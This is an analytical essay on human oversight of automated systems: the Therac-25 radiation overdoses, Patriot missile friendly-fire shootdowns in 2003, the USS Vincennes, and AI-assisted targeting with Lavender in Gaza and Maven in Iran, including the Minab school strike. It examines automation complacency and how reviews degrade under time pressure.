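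As Leveson and Turner explain, the operator had made the correction too quickly for the software. Once an operator had entered a mode and an energy, the program spent about eight seconds setting the magnets that bend the beam. Because of a programming error, it checked for changes only during the first part of that time. The operator had reached the bottom of the screen, gone back to fix the letter and returned within those eight seconds. Her correction changed the screen and the turntable but not the beam settings.

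After a moment the machine shut down, and the screen showed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause". A sheet attached to the machine translated the code as "dose input 2". An AECL technician later testified that this meant a dose either too high or too low, but nothing at the hospital explained that. The dose display showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 the operator had requested, about 3%. The reading was low because the beam had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it. She pressed P, for "proceed", as she always did after a pause. The machine fired again and stopped with the same message.

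The patient felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the beam hit him a second time. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator didn't know anything was wrong until the patient pounded on the door. Later simulations suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times his prescription, in less than a second and on a spot about a centimetre across. A doctor suspected an electric shock and sent him home, and the hospital treated other patients on the machine for the rest of the day. He lost the use of his left arm, both legs and his voice, and died five months later.

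### Why operators pressed P

The machine responded to a fault with either a "treatment suspend", which required a complete reset, or a "treatment pause", which let the operator resume treatment with the old settings by pressing P once. Operators could resume this way up to five times before the machine required a reset. Malfunction 54 produced only a pause, so the interface presented a possible overdose as a minor fault.

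Some messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual did not mention these codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explanation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, noted in a memo that neither manual indicated that a malfunction could put a patient at risk. *Medical Devices*, Leveson's later version of the account, adds that AECL had expected to use the messages only during its own development work.

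One operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions. The machine often stopped because of a low dose rate, and she turned it back on. Her instructors had told her about "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

Given that experience, pressing P was a reasonable habit. Suppose a clinic had ten stops a day for two years of 250 working days each, and only one stop was dangerous. An operator who always pressed P would be right 4,999 times out of 5,000. People who approve software prompts all day form a similar habit. But a needless reset takes a few minutes and a second overdose can kill the patient, so the designers should not have left the choice to habit.

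The overdose also looked like the most familiar of the harmless faults, because the display showed too little radiation. Only the error code might have distinguished the two. AECL's engineers later ran the Tyler machine for a day without producing Malfunction 54, so it was probably rare, but the number alone gave the operator no reason to treat it differently from the other 63.

AECL had also weakened a check to save operators time. In the original design, operators set some values by hand in the treatment room and typed them again at the terminal, and the machine compared the two sets. Operators complained that this took too long, so before installing the first machine AECL let them copy the values by pressing return. The comparison could not catch mistakes in values copied this way, but the screen still showed "verified". The shortcut also helped operators finish an edit within the dangerous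 eight seconds.

In July 1985, a Therac-25 at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, shut down five times while treating a patient. The display read "no dose" each time, and the operator kept pressing P, the key to proceed, until the machine no longer allowed it. A technician then found nothing wrong, and the staff treated six more patients that day. A technician from AECL, the manufacturer, later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

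### The patients nobody believed

The display misled the operators, but the hospitals and AECL could also examine the patients' burns. In the first four cases, they looked for some other explanation or for a fault outside the software.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | First explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Her disease, or a normal reaction |
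| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | A faulty switch |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | "Cause unknown" |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Electric shock |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Overdose |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Overdose |

The doses are rough estimates. Clinics that simulated the faults got very different results because the software started the beam at different pulse rates on different machines.

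The woman in Marietta felt "this red-hot sensation" and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam, and AECL's engineers told him three days later that it could not. Her doctors kept sending her for treatment on the same machine. About two weeks after the accident, Still saw a matching red patch on her back, as though a burn had passed through her body. She eventually lost her breast and the use of her arm. The hospital had no printout of the treatment because the machine's printing feature was disabled.

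After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position. It could not reproduce the failure, and told the FDA that it could not be firm about the cause. Yet after changing the switch arrangement, it told hospitals that the new design was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Leveson and Turner guess that AECL got this figure by multiplying the probability that a switch would fail, typically about 1 in 100,000, by the probabilities for the other safeguards. They think a software error probably caused the accident, and if the switch did not cause it, such a calculation is weak evidence of safety.

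The figure also made the next injury harder to recognize. In Yakima, a woman developed red stripes on her hip that resembled the slots in a tray used to shape the beam. The staff considered several causes and X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the burn. When they wrote to AECL, it replied with two pages of technical reasons why neither the machine nor an operator could have done the damage, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the claimed improvement in safety had kept the staff from believing there had been an overdose.

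AECL's engineers gave the Tyler hospital the same answer after the March accident. According to Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, they also said they knew of no overdoses, although the company knew about Hamilton and had already received the Marietta patient's lawsuit. An outside firm ruled out an electric shock. The hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April, and it overdosed another patient four days later.

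AECL used the lack of confirmed accidents as evidence against each new report, but accidents went unconfirmed partly because it had dismissed the earlier reports. Hospitals could not easily correct this, because American rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries, and clinics learned of other cases mostly through personal contacts.

Some of the initial doubt was understandable, because radiotherapy often reddens the skin and the Marietta doctors had never seen an overdose of that size. But a patient's burn was evidence that did not pass through the computer, so it could have served as an independent check, as the direct sensor lines did for the American officers in 1980. Leveson and Turner conclude that patients' reactions were the only real signs of how serious the problem was.

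### Finding the fault and correcting the machine

On 11 April the same Tyler operator made the same correction for a man with skin cancer on his face, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. The intercom was working this time, so she heard a loud noise and the patient moaning, and ran in. Hager took the machine out of service and worked with her to repeat exactly what she had done. They found that the fault depended on how fast she edited the prescription, and Hager had to practice before he could type quickly enough to produce it at will. Because the fault appeared only with fast typing, it was easy to miss in testing, and an AECL engineer failed to reproduce it until Hager told him to hurry.

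AECL's first remedy was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. The agency declared the machine defective and demanded a full plan of correction, which took more than a year to settle.

Regulators had to press for changes to the interface. In November 1985, more than four months before the first Tyler accident, Canadian officials asked AECL to make every dose-rate malfunction suspend treatment, so that operators could not resume by pressing P. Instead, AECL cut the number of permitted restarts from five to three. After the Tyler accidents, it proposed keeping the pause for some dose-rate faults, as well as the numbered codes. The FDA rejected keeping the pause and demanded better warnings. After the last accident, in January 1987, American and Canadian regulators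 had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the machine until August.

Leveson and Turner report that, under the final plan, any interruption related to the dose would suspend treatment, and the operator would have to re-enter every setting. AECL would replace the codes with meaningful messages and highlight dose-rate warnings. It would also limit the editing keys to three and add a sensor that showed operators the turntable's exact position. New interlocks would keep the beam off if the turntable was in the wrong place, and a separate hardware circuit would shut the beam down after a single excessive pulse, regardless of what the software was doing.

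Leveson (2017) says in *The Therac-25* that, as a general rule, such controls should make it easy to reach a safe state and hard to do anything that could lead to a dangerous one. The original machine did the reverse, because operators could carry on by pressing one key but needed a full reset to start again. Leveson adds that operators in some later radiotherapy accidents also could not see or react to error messages, and were blamed for the accidents.

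### How much a better display could have done

Leveson and Turner call the user interface "really a side issue in the accidents". Ed Miller, an FDA official who worked on the case, considered it more important. The first lesson he drew was that making a machine as easy as possible to use may conflict with safety.

The second Tyler accident supports Leveson and Turner. The operator did not press P, but the patient died three weeks later from a single exposure. No message that appeared after the beam had fired could have saved him. In the last Yakima accident, the operator pressed P after a pause. Each attempt probably delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads, so the easy restart may have doubled the dose. The patient already had terminal cancer, but he died of complications related to the overdose. A better interface could therefore have prevented some of the harm, mainly from repeated exposures, but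 it could not have prevented the first exposure.

The Yakima overdose came from a different programming error than the editing error found at Tyler, so correcting the Tyler error would not have prevented it. The software used a counter to decide whether to check the turntable, and skipped the check when the counter was at zero. The counter could go no higher than 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator happened to press the "set" button when the counter was at zero, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position.

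The older Therac-20 had the editing error too. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew on the school's machine whenever a new class of students began to use it. After the Tyler accidents, he traced this to the odd ways beginners edited the settings. The same software error occurred as in Texas, but the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

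## Patriot missile crews and the automatic engagement mode

The Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units reacting to reports of enemy missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The Army had taught the crews to believe such reports, whereas the officers who dismissed the false nuclear warnings had learned from experience that theirs were wrong. Much of what is known about the crews' role comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the system since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of how Patriot crews came to make these mistakes.

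### Two ways to fire

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer sorts them into types, such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. It classifies each object by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it responds to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, an electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically.

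A crew of two worked at the console in a van. According to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student project at MIT, a tactical control officer identified targets and decided whether to engage them, and an assistant helped with identification and fired the missile. Coloured lights marked friendly objects green, unknown ones amber and hostile ones red. Bertuccelli estimated that the officer had 10 to 60 seconds to verify a launch, look at the predicted point of impact and check the target's identity. One type of Iraqi missile took three to four minutes to arrive.

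In semi-automatic mode, the system fired only after an operator authorised it, whereas in automatic mode it fired unless an operator stopped it. Operators could also abort a missile in flight.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American missile defense system of the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything it detected would be a target. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where radar tracks were much more ambiguous. Its automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few chances to influence a decision.

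When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed the mode because Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for people to control each step. After the war, the Army was convinced that the system worked. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the risks of relying on automatic operation, but he persuaded nobody. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training.

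### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming directly at them. An IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge got no response. The crew fired, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

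The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because its programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide. An aircraft coming in to land could meet them. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The Patriot crew had little information they could use to correct the computer. The Tornado's transponder was faulty, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show, so the aircrew didn't know about it. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded the codes for it into the battery's equipment. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although those codes would have made no difference if the whole transponder had lost power. The computer already treated a missing IFF reply as a sign of a missile, so the lack of a reply gave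 the crew no independent evidence that the computer was right.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown a friendly aircraft returning to base. Unlike the American officers in 1980, who had a second line to the sensors, this crew had almost no information beyond the display.

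Waiting might have saved the Tornado, because the inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Ministry of Defence says this crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, gives less than ten seconds. They may have timed different stages of the decision. The British figure is probably the better guide to how long the crew had, since it comes from a formal inquiry that shared evidence with the American investigators, and Hawley mentions his figure only in passing.

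US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command's investigators found the crew had followed the existing rules and had not been negligent. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but considered the rules part of the cause.

It is not certain which mode the battery was using. Bertuccelli wrote that both shootdowns were believed to have happened in automatic mode, whereas the Ministry of Defence describes the crew launching the missile. If the crew chose to fire, requiring their approval would not have prevented the accident.

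### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they had batteries keep the computer in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so the system could not fire. Standby status was then the only thing preventing an automatic launch.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's account. One Patriot battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted the battalion's command centre, which also classified the jet's path as a missile's. Seconds later, a second battery detected what it took to be a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each report made the others seem more reliable. The command centre ordered the launch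 of two missiles, which destroyed the jet and killed its pilot.

Hawley gives a different account of both the track and the order. He writes that electromagnetic interference had created a false ballistic missile track on the display. The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but had forgotten or did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

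*Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a December 2004 news story reposted by NBC News Clone, quotes Central Command's summary, according to which the centre ordered the battery "to launch status". That wording fits Hawley's account better than a direct order to fire would. In his account, the wording of the command did not make its consequence clear, and the improvised safeguard depended on the director remembering a setting on someone else's console.

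The source of the false track remains uncertain. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had studied Patriot's performance in the 1991 war, suggested that neighbouring batteries might have picked up one another's radar signals, according to MIT Technology Review. If so, the second battery's report did little to confirm the first, because the same interference could have misled both. The jet's transponder might not have helped either, since the track on the display did not come from the jet.

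An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed there was enough evidence to abort the attack after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight. The pilot's father said the missiles hit less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch, which would have left very little time to reconsider. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

### A good record and the wrong evidence

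The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The board also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air defence units did not share information well enough, so a battery could be "very much alone".

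The board also criticized the poor match between the system and the war. Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of fighting. American units fired at only 11 supposed missiles, and two of those engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. That rate is more useful for judging whether to fire at a reported missile than the rate of about one shootdown per 20,000 sorties, which makes the system look almost perfect. However, the 18% figure leaves out any false tracks that crews rejected.

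There is a serious argument for firing anyway. Bertuccelli pointed out that a missed missile could kill thousands of people, while a mistaken shot at a military aircraft would probably kill fewer than ten. With no other evidence, a crew that believed a track had an 82% chance of being a missile could reasonably fire.

This argument is much weaker for the Tornado. All nine correct engagements were against ballistic missiles, and the Tornado was the only supposed anti-radiation missile that American crews fired at. Success against ballistic missiles therefore gave little reason to trust the computer when it reported a different weapon, particularly one that would have threatened the battery's radar rather than a city.

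### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate. He wanted to know how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He also worried about what he called their "absolute trust in automation".

Hawley thought the problem began long before the crews reached Iraq. Developers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, the arrangement Bainbridge had warned about. Nobody had worked out what the remaining tasks were or tested whether people could do them. Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks, but training and procedures did not cover this. The developers assumed that operators would make up for the errors.

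Training made Patriot crews unlikely to question the computer's decisions. Crews practised fixed routines, much as they practised setting up the equipment, and the Army judged them by how smoothly they carried them out. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" because they did little to develop judgement. A crew could pass every drill without having faced a track that the computer had got wrong. The Army also tended to give inexperienced people key positions in the firing chain.

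In Hawley's view, crews needed to know how the computer reached its classifications, when those were likely to be wrong and what other information they could use to check them. Without such expertise, he wrote, the system was in effect fully automatic even with a crew present. Official policy required "positive human control" over such weapons but never clearly defined it, so developers and commanders could say they had met the requirement by putting "a warm body" at the console.

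The two accidents support some parts of this diagnosis better than others. The British inquiry described the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but found that their training had concentrated on generic threats and neglected false alarms. More expertise might have led them to question the report or wait. But it could not have supplied the missing communications or repaired the transponder, and much of the evidence was inaccessible to the crew by the standard Jovchevski and colleagues propose. Hawley had also been warning about automatic operation for more than a decade, so he had reason to see the accidents as confirmation. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board both criticised the way the Army had trained crews to trust the system. Hawley did not put most of the blame on the crews, who had done what the Army taught them.

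### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, responded to the second accident by forbidding batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the fighting. No more missiles came, so the effect of the restriction on missile defence was never tested. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

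The Army later replaced the improvised use of standby with a feature called Weapon Safe. Hawley explained in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that it requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. This could well have saved the F/A-18 if the tactical director never meant to fire, but it would have been less help to the Tornado, because the operators who shot it down apparently did mean to fire.

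The Army made other changes to improve decisions. It developed a coordination centre for battalion command posts to give those deciding whether to fire a wider view than two operators in a van could get. It also added incidents like those of 2003 to training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley considered the Army's acceptance that the system could be wrong perhaps the most important change.

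Hawley did not think the changes were enough. In a 2006 test of new software intended to correct many of the problems, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often. His team then demonstrated training based on deliberate practice with expert instructors. The results were good, and units could afterwards acquire the extra equipment, but the Army did little to change its training. After a later test, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester found that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that training was not substantially longer, that the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient, and that crews still made similar errors when tests departed from the scripted scenarios.

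Hawley had come to doubt that even good training would make people reliable supervisors of such a system, because they are poor at staying alert for rare events. But he did not want to abandon the automatic mode, because operators who checked every decision could be overwhelmed in an attack by many missiles at once. He wanted crews to learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it more closely.

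### The opposite error aboard USS Vincennes

Hawley lists the USS Vincennes among the well-known accidents that the Army's reviews of Patriot had ignored, but the cruiser's crew misreported data that their system had got right. On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system had correctly tracked an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a military code, which probably came from another aircraft on the ground. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that the system had worked as designed and that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to distort the data. It still recommended improving the display, because the large screens in front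 of the captain did not show altitude. Critics gave the display more of the blame. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, operators had to read its altitude as a number on a small screen and compare it with earlier readings during a battle. More distrust of the system would not have helped this crew, because its altitude data were correct.

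## AI-recommended bombing targets in Gaza and Iran

Patriot crews judged one radar track at a time, often in less than a minute. Militaries also use software that lists people or places to bomb. Reviewers of these lists face no incoming missile, so they could in principle wait a day for better evidence. But they have to confirm a name or a set of coordinates that they did not research themselves. The software either proposed the target from more data than anyone could read or took it from a file that someone else compiled years earlier.

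Mistakes in choosing bombing targets are also harder to notice afterwards. When a Patriot battery shot down a friendly jet, its own side knew because it had lost an aircraft. If a bomb kills a man whom software wrongly marked as a militant, the army may never find out, and then the officer who approved the strike can't learn from the mistake.

### How Lavender scored people

Most of what is publicly known about Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza, comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. It relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets.

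By their account, the software learned the characteristics of known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and looked for the same characteristics among Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. The book's examples of incriminating features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. The commander complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

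In earlier wars, the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and an officer had to cross-check the evidence on each one. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, it decided that any member of Hamas's military wing could be bombed at home, whatever their rank. Nobody had routinely tracked the junior members, so the army used Lavender to find them. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people.

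That number depended on where officers set the threshold. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that commanders shouted for more targets. When officers defined a Hamas operative more loosely, the machine began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the system's selections by hand and found that it had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people the system marked, about 3,700 were misidentified. That is only about one in 600 of the residents who were not militants, so a list can be 10% wrong even when the software classifies nearly everyone correctly.

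The true error rate may have been higher than the test found, because a lower threshold normally adds weaker cases. Suppose a list of 20,000 names is 10% wrong, and a lower threshold adds 10,000 names of which 30% are wrong. The longer list is then about 17% wrong, but officers who remember the original test will still believe the figure is 10%. The test result also depended on what counted as affiliation. A source who had worked with the data scientists said that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely when training the system and included civil defence workers.

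### What officers checked in 20 seconds

The sources said the only identity check required for alleged junior militants was whether the target was a man. The armed wings have no women, so a woman's name or voice meant the machine had probably made a mistake. B. reviewed dozens of targets a day, spending about 20 seconds on each. He told Abraham that he had "zero added value as a human" and only stamped the machine's choices. Officers had checked more thoroughly at first, but stopped doing so once the system seemed right most of the time, which is how automation complacency usually develops.

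The check could hardly ever reject a correct target, so its false override rate was close to zero, and catching even a few mistakes would lower the final error rate. But B. said most of the machine's mistakes came from a militant giving his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, and the check could not detect any of those. Catching one mistake in ten would have cut the error rate from 10% to 9%.

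The army then assessed civilian deaths separately. Sources said that in the first weeks it allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, without weighing each case. Other software, including a system called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered his family home. The procedure therefore increased the harm from mistaken identity, because the bomb also killed people nobody had accused of anything.

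Some officers defended the arrangement. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another said it made sense to spend time verifying a senior commander but not a junior militant, and to accept the resulting errors. This is the case for deferring to a machine with a good record, but it would be stronger if officers had been unable to check the machine's output. According to the sources, officers could have examined the raw intelligence but were not required to.

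### The Israeli army's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account. In a statement published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) and reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each one.

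Much of this is compatible with what the officers said about their practice, because the IDF was describing its rules. Its denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with other evidence. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. According to an interview with Abraham that the AI Incident Database reposted, the IDF had acknowledged in November 2023 that it used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace".

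These statements establish that the army had a tool for ranking people and that it generated targets quickly, but not how long officers spent on each name or how often the machine was wrong. About nine months into the war, RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, pointed out that nobody could fully check the claims without access to the IDF's systems, though it said the evidence suggested that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Some independent evidence emerged about other tools, but the figures of 20 seconds and 10% still come only from Abraham's sources. According to Human Rights Watch's *Gaza*, researchers found operational data in the source code of the IDF's evacuation website in May 2024, apparently posted by mistake. The data seemed to come from systems for monitoring people's movements and projecting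 how many civilians an attack would harm.

### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a war on Iran. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reported for the Arms Control Association that senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests and ranks targets, and lets staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). It condenses hours or days of work into minutes. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, scanned and summarised documents for it.

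*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* (The Decoder) reported that Claude and Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, a count of suggestions rather than strikes. Neither figure shows how many of the targets struck were new suggestions and how many came from existing lists.

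On the first day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It reportedly killed at least 175 people, including about 120 children, according to a letter from Democratic senators that the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. Later images showed that the watchtowers were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. The military's target file still listed the school as part of the base.

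### What officials and companies have said about the strike

People briefed on the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that officers at Central Command, which ran the war, had created the coordinates from outdated data. The data came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which had labelled the school a military target. When such data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to check them against newer images.

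Later reports suggested that the military had the right information. According to summaries in the senators' letter and The Decoder, an analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the remark in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. The database's core dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

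The platform that staff used to develop targets had built-in alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarizes CNN's reporting. Officials said commanders had seen these warnings. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, according to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

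A warning like this is much less effective if it appears on a large share of the targets. Nobody has published how many Iranian targets carried one, but The Decoder notes that American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. If hundreds of entries carried the same alert, commanders could not have used it to pick out the school, and they would have had to delay much of the opening attack to heed it. That would explain the decision but not excuse it, because the alerts showed that commanders did not know what was at those sites.

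Officials disagree about AI's role. According to Newsweek, press reports citing American officials blamed over-reliance on AI, along with the old intelligence and the ignored warnings. But officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The Times also wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets", though it helps Maven and other software to pick out points of interest. Former military officials told Albergotti that the people who compiled the list were at fault. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake, but this is a guess, because nobody is known to have checked the list with AI. Software that takes its targets from an outdated database will repeat the database's mistakes unless somebody also has it search for newer evidence.

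Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, The Next Web, June 2026). Both companies have an interest in these answers, and Amodei's leaves open what the person giving approval could see.

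No published inquiry has settled the matter. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April. In July Cohen reported that the military had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the imagery and intelligence on a strike. One official told CNN that the separate investigation had replaced it. In September *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, cited officials involved in the investigation as saying that the military knew within hours that it was responsible. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, were withholding the findings until after the 3 November elections. Newsweek wrote that the Pentagon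 had still not released them by 26 November.

It is therefore unknown whether Maven recommended the site or only displayed it, what the person who approved the strike saw, and how long that person looked. It is also unclear whether Central Command carried out target vetting, an optional check on the underlying intelligence. One former senior intelligence official said that skipping this check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

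### How much time a fast pace leaves

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that is the time per target only if one person approves them all. In general,

minutes per target = (reviewers × minutes each reviewer works) ÷ (targets × reviewers needed for each target)

The Pentagon has not published its staffing figures, so the ones in this table are invented and the results are only an illustration. The results assume 1,000 targets, one reviewer for each target, and reviewers who spend no time on anything else.

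| Assumed staffing | Time per target |
|---|---|
| One commander approving everything for 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 10 reviewers, one 12-hour shift each | 7 minutes |
| 50 reviewers, one 12-hour shift each | 36 minutes |
| 50 reviewers, two 12-hour shifts each in the 48 hours before the attack | 72 minutes |
| 50 analysts, 20 eight-hour days of planning | 8 hours |

If two people had to examine each target, the times would halve. The times vary so widely that it is impossible to tell from the pace of the strikes alone whether anyone examined the targets properly. The final approver may have had a minute and a half for a file that others had spent a day on, or for one that nobody had opened in years.

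For Lavender, the officers gave the review time directly, so the total time needed can be calculated from it. At 20 seconds per name, one officer working eight hours a day could have checked all 37,000 names in 26 days. Fifty names a day would have taken B. about 17 minutes. He had other duties, but the checks seem to have been short as much because of what the army asked for as because of a lack of time. A hundred officers could have spent an hour on every name and finished in about 46 working days, though the army would then have bombed fewer people in the first weeks.

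### Whether the real review happens earlier

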